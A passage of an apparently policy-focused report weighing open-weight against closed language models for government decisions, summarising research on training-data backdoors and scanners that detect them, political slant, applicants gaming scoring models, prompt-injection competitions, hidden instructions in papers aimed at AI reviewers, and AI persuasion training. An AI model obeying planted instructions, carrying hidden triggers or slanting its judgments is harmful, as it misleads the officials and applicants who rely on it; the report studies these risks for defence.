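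Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to plant a harmless behaviour, in which the model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to plant it, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

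This makes poisoning look much more practical, but it doesn't show that someone could rig a benefits decision. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues don't know whether a subtler one would take more documents. They also did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training developers do afterwards. In a related experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. DeepSeek's full R1 is also about 50 times the size of the largest model they tested.

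Closed models are exposed to the same problem because their developers also train on web data. Souly and colleagues got similar results when they fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo on partly poisoned examples. In both, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Publishing a model does change who can examine it after training.

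### Scanning a downloaded model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built by a Microsoft team for agencies and others who have a model's files but don't know what a backdoor in it might do. The team found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner therefore prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, using 510 settings, and collects phrases that keep coming up. It then puts each phrase in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the model processes the phrase almost separately from the question, its range of likely answers narrows, and its answer moves away from the usual one. Finally, it compares the model's replies with and without the ten most suspicious phrases.

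Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that responded to a trigger with a fixed hostile reply. It detected 36 of them (88%), as well as five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. The scanner didn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of the phrase was often enough to set off the behaviour.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time.

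The tested models had at most 14 billion weights, and nearly all the triggers were fixed phrases. The scanner's last step is a bigger problem for public bodies, because it has to measure a particular kind of change in the model's output. The tested versions looked for near-identical replies or security flaws in code. A backdoor in the housing model would replace one plausible recommendation with another, and somebody would have to write and test a new measure to detect that. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and says it isn't a "silver bullet".

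There is also some doubt about the first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one related to the backdoor. The researchers used one setting, while the scanner uses 510, so their experiment tests the idea behind the scanner more than the scanner itself.

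An agency can also watch for a backdoor while the model is running. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a detector that read the internal activity of a backdoored test model to spot inputs containing the trigger. It scored above 0.99 on the same scale as the lie detectors, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The detector can raise an alarm only after somebody has used the trigger, but this may be soon enough to stop a payment.

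Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover than fixed phrases. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers such as the year being 2028, which a text can convey in many ways. They knew what the backdoor did and tried to work out what triggered it. They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Political slant in released models

Evaluations of models that people download have found plenty of slant. Much of this work examines Chinese models, because Chinese regulations cover political content and the models are popular. According to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen over 3 billion times, and its users include Airbnb and Uber.

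The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Its September 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones did. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The model therefore had a slant, but most of its answers didn't show it, even though the questions were chosen to provoke it.

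CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. This is evidence of weak safeguards and doesn't suggest a backdoor. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary saying that the report shows "American AI dominates", so the publisher had a stake in the result.

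In December 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, about as many as DeepSeek's most censored model, while its answers in English agreed with 7%. Testing only in English would miss most of the slant, which could matter to an immigration office that uses Kimi to read Chinese documents. CAISI's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost but gives no figures on slant.

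Western models also show some pro-China slant. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the model-testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models. Some Chinese models sharply criticised the Chinese government, and some non-Chinese models repeated its narratives. Most models, including American ones, gave answers more favourable to China when asked in Simplified Chinese than in English, but the gap was much larger for the Chinese models.

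Ozerov cites research by Waight and colleagues (2026), who found that models tend to be more favourable to a country with little press freedom when they answer in its language. If most of the available text in a language comes from a controlled press, a model can pick up the press's views without anybody intending it. This probably explains much of the American models' language gap.

That explanation is less convincing as a full account of the Chinese models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors* compared how groups of topics affected Qwen2.5 internally and found that topics politically sensitive in China stood out most, which it presents as a sign that the developer added the censorship after the initial training. DeepSeek's answers also changed between versions. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52% of sensitive questions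 in Chinese, but the original R1, built from V3, did so for only 30%.

Retraining seems to reduce a model's slant without reliably removing it. *Guided Intelligence*, a report on the site of Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency (MPF), found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to train the slant out. Ozerov found that some retrained versions of Qwen leaned less towards China, but that the original lean could still come through.

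A model's home country is also a poor guide to its leanings on other subjects. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan gave models more than 400 international crisis scenarios. DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and a small Llama model all favoured more aggressive responses than OpenAI's GPT-4o. A foreign ministry that rejected DeepSeek for its aggressive responses and chose Llama could get similar advice.

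The results also sometimes changed substantially when Ozerov made models answer only yes or no, and the models then reasoned more often about which answer the tester expected. Some models also showed slant in routine tasks, inserting official terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. An agency should therefore test a model on the work it will do. None of these evaluations tested how a model decides a citizen's complaint against a Chinese office, so they provide little evidence about whether the system in Zhanjiang favours the government in such cases.

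### Political terms and insecure code

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive details about who a program was for could make DeepSeek R1 write less secure code, though such details should make no difference to security. Without them, about 19% of the programs it wrote had serious security flaws. When the request said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%.

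CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggested that training the model to follow the party line may have given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its work on unrelated tasks. Other researchers have similarly found that training a model to misbehave in one narrow area made it misbehave in others. The Tibet figure may also overstate the effect, because it was among the largest differences CrowdStrike reported, and picking out the largest of many comparisons tends to exaggerate an effect.

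The model also refused to write programs for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, in about 45% of cases. It sometimes refused after planning the whole program in its reasoning. A user who gets a refusal knows that something is wrong, but an office that received the insecure program would probably install it.

If the side-effect explanation is right, an agency can't protect itself by asking whether the developer is honest. A model could treat certain applicants worse because of training that had nothing to do with benefits. The tenants' group could find this by varying place names and religions, as well as surnames, in its paired claims.

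### Does slanted advice change decisions?

A slant in a model that only advises officials does no harm if they ignore it. Controlled experiments suggest that people often don't.

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to read descriptions of mental health crises and decide whether to send medical help or the police. Without advice, their choices showed no bias by race or religion. When they received a biased model's recommendations on what to do, clinicians and non-clinicians alike sent the police more often if the person in crisis was an African-American or Muslim man.

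For some participants, the same biased system only flagged a risk of violence and recommended nothing. Their decisions stayed unbiased. A model that proposes a sentence, like the one in Jinghai, may therefore be riskier than one that comments on an official's finished draft, like the one in Zhanhua. But comments can still be slanted, and a reviewer who reads hundreds of them may come to rely on them.

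A chatbot's political slant can influence its users' decisions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had about 300 American Democrats and Republicans play a mayor dividing money between city services. Each participant talked to a chatbot with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant before making their final choices. People moved towards the chatbot's slant, even when it went against their own party. Those who knew more about AI were affected slightly less.

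Both experiments used hypothetical decisions, and nobody had to defend a choice to a court or to voters. A real official has more to lose from a bad decision but also has more cases to get through. The experiments also used models that had been given a strong, consistent slant, while most of DeepSeek's answers in the CAISI test did not repeat party narratives. The experiments show that a slant can get past the person who signs the decision, but an agency can't use them to estimate how many of its decisions a particular model would change.

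### Would queries have been enough?

Publication helped outsiders find some of these problems, which is a fair argument for open weights. But most of the slant tests needed only the models' replies. Ozerov asked closed American models the same questions, and CrowdStrike could have sent its programming requests to DeepSeek's own service.

Running the weights made the results easier to interpret. A company's service may filter answers, and someone who only sends queries can't easily tell a filter from a slant in the model. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots on about 30 topics and found almost the same censorship in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin, while CAISI found that censorship in Kimi differed greatly between languages. The models and questions were different, but filters on the chatbots may partly explain why the results were too. Jamestown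 Foundation's *DeepSeek* reports that DeepSeek's answers were still biased after testers removed the censorship code. An agency that downloads the weights would get this bias even without the company's filters.

Published weights also give testers a copy of the model that doesn't change. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI ran that model itself on cloud machines, so it can repeat the test years later.

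Microsoft's backdoor scanner has to measure what happens inside the model, so it doesn't work through an ordinary service. An inspector with private access could run it on a closed model, but a benefits office that has downloaded an open-weight model can scan its own copy, including any changes a contractor has made.

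## Does publishing a model make its decisions easier to game?

If an agency uses a published model, an applicant can download it, test different versions of an application, and submit the one that scores best. This doesn't require a hidden backdoor, and it may not require lying. Researchers have studied this problem for years, mostly with decision rules much simpler than a language model.

### How people respond to a rule they know

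*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to admit promising students. Children from homes with many books tend to do well, so the school could use the number of books as a guide. But once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books, and the number stops predicting how well their children will do.

Hardt and colleagues model this as a game with two moves. The school publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each applicant. An applicant whose true details are *x* then submits details *y*, at a cost *c(x, y)*. Acceptance is worth 1 to the applicant and rejection is worth −1, so an applicant the rule would reject will change their details to get accepted if the cost is less than 2. The school wants its decisions to be correct for applicants' true details.

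A school that knows these costs can allow for them. If most families can afford 100 extra books, it can demand 100 more than it wants. This makes its decisions more accurate, but families who already had enough books now have to buy more. In an experiment with spam data from a Brazilian social network, a rule designed this way beat a standard one even when spammers gamed it only a little and the designers had misjudged how hard gaming would be.

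The method works less well for a language model that reads free text. Rewording an application takes almost no effort, and nobody can list in advance all the wordings that would raise its score. If the agency raised the pass mark to compensate, it would mostly hurt applicants who wrote and submitted one honest draft.

### Why secrecy has costs

An agency might respond by keeping its model secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that secret information can leak and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions, but they accept that some rules may work well only if they are kept secret.

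In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as a decision rule's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. They then simulated a lender that used Hardt's method, with 20,222 real loan requests from the website Prosper. Each applicant guessed the lender's rule from a sample of other people's results.

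The lender's accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower when applicants saw only a few results than when the rule was public, and still about 4 points lower when each applicant saw 4,096 results. The lender had raised its approval threshold because it expected qualified applicants to improve their applications just enough to meet it, but those who guessed the threshold wrongly fell short. When applicants had little information, the lender refused roughly half of the qualified people it would have accepted under a public rule. One simulated applicant would have got a loan with her true details, but she changed her application because nearly everyone she knew had been refused, and the lender then refused her too.

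This is a good argument for telling people what counts in a decision, but a weaker one for publishing a language model. The lender's rule used six features, such as available credit and length of credit history, and an applicant could understand it. A housing claimant can learn nothing from seventy billion weights without knowing how to run tests. An agency could explain its criteria in plain language and keep the model private. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy made decisions more accurate. Their lender had already designed its rule to withstand gaming, which an office that installs a chatbot has probably not done.

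If an agency publishes the weights and prompt of a model that scores applications, an applicant knows everything that determines the score. Security engineers follow the principle, set out by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Encryption programs can be public because each user has a secret key and can replace it if somebody steals it. A scoring model has no key, so to follow this principle the agency would need to add a secret that it can change, such as which applications its staff will check by hand.

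### Practising on a downloaded copy

Suppose a city uses a language model to score grant applications, and one applicant needs a score two standard deviations above their usual one to pass. (The standard deviation measures how much their score typically varies when they reword the application.) Each new wording has about a 2.3% chance of passing.

If the city allows three attempts, the applicant has about a 7% chance of passing at least once. But if they can download the model and score 100 versions at home, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. They can then submit only a version that passes, and the city sees a single ordinary application.

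The applicant may have only a similar model, perhaps because the city retrained its copy. The benefit then depends on the correlation *r* between the two models' scores, which is 1 if they rank the wordings the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The best of 100 wordings scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the usual score on the applicant's model, but its expected score on the city's model is only 2.5*r* standard deviations above the usual.

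| What the applicant can use | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Three live attempts, no practice | 7% |
| 100 versions on an exact copy, one live attempt | 90% |
| 100 versions on a similar model, *r* = 0.8, one live attempt | About 50% |
| 100 versions on a similar model, *r* = 0.5, one live attempt | About 20% |
| 100 versions on an unrelated model, one live attempt | 2% |

These figures assume that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), that each rewording is independent of the others, that the applicant has the city's prompt, and that the score alone decides the outcome. Real rewordings by one person resemble each other, so 100 of them help less than 100 independent tries would. But an applicant can also learn from early results and do better than chance.

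An applicant's chances also depend heavily on the size of the gap. If the applicant needs three standard deviations instead of two, trying 100 versions gives a 13% chance of success and trying 1,000 gives 74%. At ten standard deviations, practice is useless. Before adopting a model, the city can reword old applications without changing the facts and measure how much the scores change. If they barely change, publishing the model gives applicants little to exploit.

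The applicant benefits from unlimited private practice, which doesn't always require the weights. If the city uses a standard closed model and its prompt is known, the applicant can pay for the same service and test the 100 versions there. The developer could notice, but 100 drafts of a grant application look like ordinary editing. A closed model protects the city better if outsiders can't use the city's version. The city could get some of this protection by privately retraining an open-weight model, though it would have to test how far this lowers *r*.

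An outsider who wants to check a refusal by rerunning it needs the prompt, but the same prompt helps the next applicant practise. The city could write a new prompt for each round of grants, publish its hash before applications open, and release the text after the decisions. Rejected applicants could then confirm that the city hadn't changed the prompt, but nobody could have practised with it. The prompt would work a little like Kerckhoffs's replaceable key, though the protection would be limited because a new prompt that covers the same qualities will probably give similar scores.

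### What audits can deter

Some applicants will lie instead of rewording their applications. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, point out that most research on gaming treats the decision rule as the organisation's only tool, although lenders and tax offices also check what people tell them.

In their worked example, an applicant can qualify honestly by earning a credential, which costs 0.6, or can exaggerate their assets, which costs 0.2. An applicant who is caught lying also loses an acceptance worth 1 and pays a penalty of 1. If the lender detects 5% of false claims, the expected cost of lying is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, which is less than the cost of the credential, so the applicant lies. If it detects 40%, lying costs 1.0, and the applicant earns the credential instead. The two options cost the same when the lender detects 20%. In their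 model, checking more than is needed to deter lying does harm, because checks sometimes lead to accusations against honest people.

An agency that can check a claim therefore doesn't have to hide how much weight the model gives it. But while a bank statement can show that a savings figure is false, audits don't help when a truthful applicant rewords an application in a style that the model scores more highly. The housing agency could have staff enter the facts in a standard form and let the model see only the form. This would be harder for grants, because the city also wants to judge the quality of the written plan.

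### How easily wording sways model judges

AI developers often use language models as judges to score other models' answers, a task similar to scoring applications. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) compared how well ten judge models resist manipulation and found that no model family was robust in all cases.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of this research, reports that changing only the prompt template, the standing instructions that tell the judge how to score, could shift robustness by up to 40 percentage points. An agency could therefore choose a robust model and lose much of the benefit by writing a poor prompt. The review also describes a successful attack on a commercial judging service that had its own defences.

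Tone can matter even when the content stays the same. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. The judges were assessing whether answers were safe, so the result doesn't predict how an apology would affect a grant application, but it does suggest that the city should include changes of tone when it tests its model.

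### Open and closed models under prompt injection

Prompt injection is a cruder way to game a model. The attacker puts text in something the model will read, such as an email or an application, to get the model to follow it as an instruction. Several public tests compare how well open-weight and closed models resist this.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which 464 participants tried to hijack 13 models from 2025 without leaving a sign in the final reply. Staff from AI companies and the British and American government institutes contributed to the analysis. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both are closed models, so the open-weight models all had rates between these two.

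Even a low success rate may not protect an agency from an attacker who can practise. If attempts were independent, an attack with a 0.5% success rate would have about a 39% chance of working at least once in 100 tries. At 8.5%, it would almost certainly work at least once. The competition results probably overstate how often attacks work in practice, because participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A benefits claimant wouldn't normally have this information.

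CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which worked on robust models in the competition often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Someone who practises on a weak open-weight model may therefore learn little about beating a stronger closed one. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks, chosen because they worked on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model but on none of the closed models, so the 95 don't show how often attacks on Qwen carry over. Bengio and colleagues warn that people may be able to use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed ones, whose developers can monitor suspicious use.

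Closed American models did better in other government tests. In its September 2025 evaluation, NIST found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those running on the American models. One of those models, gpt-oss, is open-weight, so the gap may be due as much to the developer as to openness.

Open-weight models have since improved. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluated a model that was probably the most capable open-weight one when it was released in June. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. When CAISI used a program to develop new attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI ran the closed models with their developers' extra safeguards and ran GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights on its own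 servers. An agency would choose between much the same setups, but the result doesn't show how much of the difference came from the models themselves.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

People also game models whose weights they have never seen. In June 2025, readers discovered that some researchers had hidden text in their papers telling any AI reviewer to praise the work. Academic reviewers are supposed to judge papers themselves, but some paste them into a chatbot. The researchers couldn't know which model a reviewer would use, so they hoped the instruction would work on most models.

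How well this worked is less clear. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested a wide range of models on papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Simple hidden instructions raised acceptance to as much as 100%, but many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without them, so the instructions had little room to help. *Publish to Perish* (2025) found the same problem in a small test on two papers, which the model rated at 8 or above even without hidden text.

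Studies of review scores found moderate effects. *MMReview* (2025) reports that most models raised their scores, typically by one or two points. The models resisted better when given images as well as text. Extra reasoning made the Kimi and DeepSeek models more resistant but Qwen's less resistant. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) also found that a general instruction raised scores modestly but hardly changed the strengths and weaknesses the reviews discussed.

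The reviewer's instructions to the model can help counter hidden prompts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites a rise in average scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but its author saw no effect when he explicitly asked the model for criticism. An agency could similarly ask its model for the strongest reasons to refuse an application as well as the reasons to approve it.

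Hidden text is also easier to punish than clever wording, because it has no innocent purpose. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), ICLR now treats hidden text as research misconduct. This resembles the penalty in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model and will deter people only if the conference catches enough of them.

### Planting claims where a model will find them

A model that searches the web can also pick up misleading material that nobody submitted to it. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested this on Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 5 and the French model Mistral Large. The questions covered subjects that Kremlin-aligned websites promote and mainstream news barely mentions, so a search finds mostly the Kremlin-aligned side.

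Claude repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. They differed more in how they presented these claims. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral stated it as fact in 48% and Claude in 28%, while Mistral questioned or contradicted it in 20% and Claude in 60%. Over all 128 answers, Mistral therefore stated such a claim as fact about a third of the time and Claude about a fifth.

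The results don't clearly compare an open-weight model with a closed one, because the Global Disinformation Index calls the second model only "Mistral Large". That name covers several versions, and Mistral has published the weights of only some of them. Openness probably made little difference anyway, because the claims came from web pages that the models found while answering.

The 70% figure is for questions chosen to be difficult. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports a larger audit in which leading chatbots repeated Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier studies suggested, especially on general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots gave the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

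The language of a question can affect which sources an AI assistant cites more than the subject does. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers from four closed AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the vote, which suggests that the assistants' ordinary search methods, rather than a campaign aimed at the election, caused most of the difference.

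An asylum office, for example, could have the same problem if it let a model search for news about a claimant's village. Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. When the Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. Claude still agreed with the contested claims about as often as before, though 34 answers are too few to rule out an effect.

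### Buterin's case against a single AI that hands out money

In September 2025 a security researcher, Eito Miyamura, showed that a calendar invitation with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT leak a user's private emails. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, responded that the same weakness makes "naive AI governance" a bad idea. If an AI allocates funding, he wrote, people will put a jailbreak plus "gimme all the money" wherever they can, as ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports. (A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its rules.)

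His argument applies to open-weight and closed models alike. A single model that controls a large fund gives attackers one target, and anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it until somebody notices. Publishing the weights would make it easier to search for flaws in private.

Buterin's alternative is "info finance", which he proposed in 2024. Anyone can enter a model in an open market, anyone can check the models' decisions, and a human jury evaluates them. He argues that this is more robust because several models are in use at once, and because both the people who enter models and outside speculators have a financial reason to find problems and correct them quickly (quoted in Richardson, 2025, *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*).

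Suppose a fund receives 1,000 applications and a jury can study only 20. Competing models score all 1,000, and the fund pays each model's owner according to how closely the model's scores matched the jury's on those 20. Nobody knows beforehand which 20 the jury will choose, so each owner has a reason to make sure their model scores every application carefully. The jury's judgments on 20 applications then influence the decisions on all 1,000.

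The size of the penalties matters here for the same reason as in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's audits. If an applicant offers a model's owner $1,000 for a high score, and the jury has a 2% chance of checking that application, the bribe is worth taking unless the owner stands to lose at least $50,000. Few people would risk that much to enter a model. The fund could let rivals pay to send a suspicious score to the jury, which would make checks on bribed scores much more likely.

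Sreeram Kannan, who founded the blockchain project EigenLayer, objected that a market needs a correct answer to settle on, but the question of which public project deserves money often has none. A jury can supply an answer, but the models then compete to predict the jury's opinion. If jurors like polished writing, the models will reward it too. A fund that would otherwise have used a human committee may still find this acceptable.

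Kannan also expected developers to solve jailbreaks fairly quickly. Bengio and colleagues report that, by developers' own figures, the success rate of prompt injection fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high. Every model in the 2026 competition study failed at least once, so a fund shouldn't yet rely on such a fix.

Competing models might also be vulnerable to the same attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several model families, and entrants in an open market might well build on the same few open-weight models because they are cheap. The fund's models would then be much less varied than they seemed. Another commenter suggested limiting an AI's powers with smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that enforce fixed rules. A cap on each grant would limit the loss from any one successful attack, but the model could still choose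 the wrong projects.

### Settling prediction markets with a fixed model

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Somebody has to decide whether it happened, and contract wording that seemed clear at the start can turn out to be ambiguous. If the people who decide also hold contracts, they may be tempted to decide in their own favour.

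One proposal is to have a language model settle prediction markets. Before trading starts, the market publishes the model's name and version, the prompt, the rules for finding evidence and hashes of the files, so that nobody can change the model after seeing which side stands to win. An open-weight model suits this well because traders can test how it interprets the contract before they buy, and can rerun the decision afterwards. A developer might withdraw a closed model before a long-running market ends.

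But committing to a model in advance also gives manipulators months to practise against it. They can try to influence its decision by changing what it reads, without altering the weights or the prompt. A trader with a large position could use a downloaded copy to test whether articles supporting one outcome would sway the decision, and then publish them. The incentive to do this grows with the amount of money in the market.

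The Global Disinformation Index study asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. According to the study, Russia had not, but the model's answers ranged from no evidence of a takeover to stating it as fact. A contract on that question could have paid either side, depending on which run counted. The market could remove the randomness by fixing the settings and saving the evidence, as an agency would for a rerun, but it might then get the same wrong answer every time. It would do better to limit the evidence to sources named in advance, use several different models, and send the case to human judges when the models' answers differ.

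## How far can a fine-tuned open model move votes and polls?

People who can't manipulate the model behind a decision can try to influence the voters instead. A language model could argue with voters one at a time. It could also pose as voters by answering polls, commenting on draft rules or voting under invented names. Several large experiments have measured how well models persuade people, and some used open-weight models.

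### The largest persuasion experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with British adults for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of one side, and then rated it again. The experiments covered 707 statements and 19 models, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The reported total of 76,977 participants includes many people more than once, and the number of individuals was 42,357.

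The researchers compared the final ratings of people who talked to the chatbot with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, which removes changes that would have happened anyway. An effect of 9 points means that people who talked to the chatbot ended up 9 points closer to its side, on average, than the control group. It doesn't mean that 9% of them changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees with the statement.

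When the researchers gave all the models the same chat training, larger models persuaded people better. A tenfold increase in the computing used for the original training went with about 1.8 extra points of opinion change. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the participant's background and stated reasons added less than half a point, so a campaign would gain little from collecting personal data on voters.

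### Training a model to persuade

The researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. One was to fine-tune Meta's Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

The other used a reward model trained to predict how far a conversation would move a person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This method leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged.

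| Model | No persuasion training | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights (open) | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights (open) | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 (closed) | 8.6 | not tested | 8.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 (closed) | 11.4 | not tested | 11.5 | not tested |

In Hackenburg and colleagues' second experiment, the reward model added 2.3 points on the 100-point scale to a baseline of 7.3 across the two Llama models. Imitation added 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

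With the reward model, the smaller Llama, which can run on a good laptop, was about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. In the third experiment, however, a newer version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinion by 11.8 points without any persuasion training.

The reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service on 56,283 conversations with people. This large closed model selected which of the small Llama's replies people saw, so the result doesn't show that a small open-weight model can match GPT-4o on its own.

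The study also gives little support to the idea that fine-tuning is what makes open weights dangerous for persuasion. Imitation training, which changed the weights, had no measurable effect on persuasion. Using a reward model to choose between replies works on any model that will write several of them, and the researchers used it on closed models too. It added only 0.6 points on average for closed models, possibly because their replies varied less.

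The table may also understate how far an ordinary downloaded model can move opinion. To compare models fairly, the researchers gave most of the open ones their own basic chat training instead of using the developers' finished versions. In the first experiment, they tested one model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with 72 billion weights, both ways. It moved opinion by 6.3 points with the researchers' chat training and by 8.7 points with Alibaba's. That difference is about as large as the gain from the reward model, and anyone who downloads the finished version gets it without doing any more training.

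### What open models and public data can do

A small group that wanted to repeat this using only open-weight models could train one of them as the reward model, though the experiments don't show how well that would work. The data would be harder to replace, because the researchers have kept the conversations private to protect participants.

The group could collect its own conversations. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations would take about 8,400 hours of people's time, or roughly $100,000 at $12 an hour. A government or a well-funded campaign could afford this, but a few activists probably couldn't. Fewer conversations might be enough, but nobody has shown how many the method needs.

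The group could also look for public data. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) did this in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They started with an 8-billion-weight Llama that somebody had already altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to make texts more persuasive until they fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites. They then trained it to imitate arguments from a public dataset, collected by Anthropic, that records how far each argument moved its readers. Finally, they used pairs of arguments for the same claim to push the model towards the more persuasive one.

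The researchers then had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny, and measured how far their opinions moved. The average change was 0.06 on the study's scale after a neutral text, 0.10 after texts by the conspiracy-trained model, and 0.18 after texts the same model wrote once it had imitated the persuasive arguments. The gain from imitation was 0.30 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, and the last stage added almost nothing.

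This is the closest anyone has come to testing what public weights and public data can do without a closed model's help, and they evidently can have some effect. But the comparison overstates the benefit of the persuasion training. A model just trained on conspiracy websites probably argues badly, so the persuasion data may mainly have repaired that damage. Hackenburg's Llamas had already learned to hold a normal conversation, which could explain why imitation didn't help them.

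Another reason for caution is that GPT-4's texts in Dalmiere and colleagues' study moved readers no more than the neutral text did, whereas a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6 points in Hackenburg's first experiment. Dalmiere and colleagues also didn't register their plan in advance, and they measured opinions only right after people read the texts.

### More claims, less accuracy

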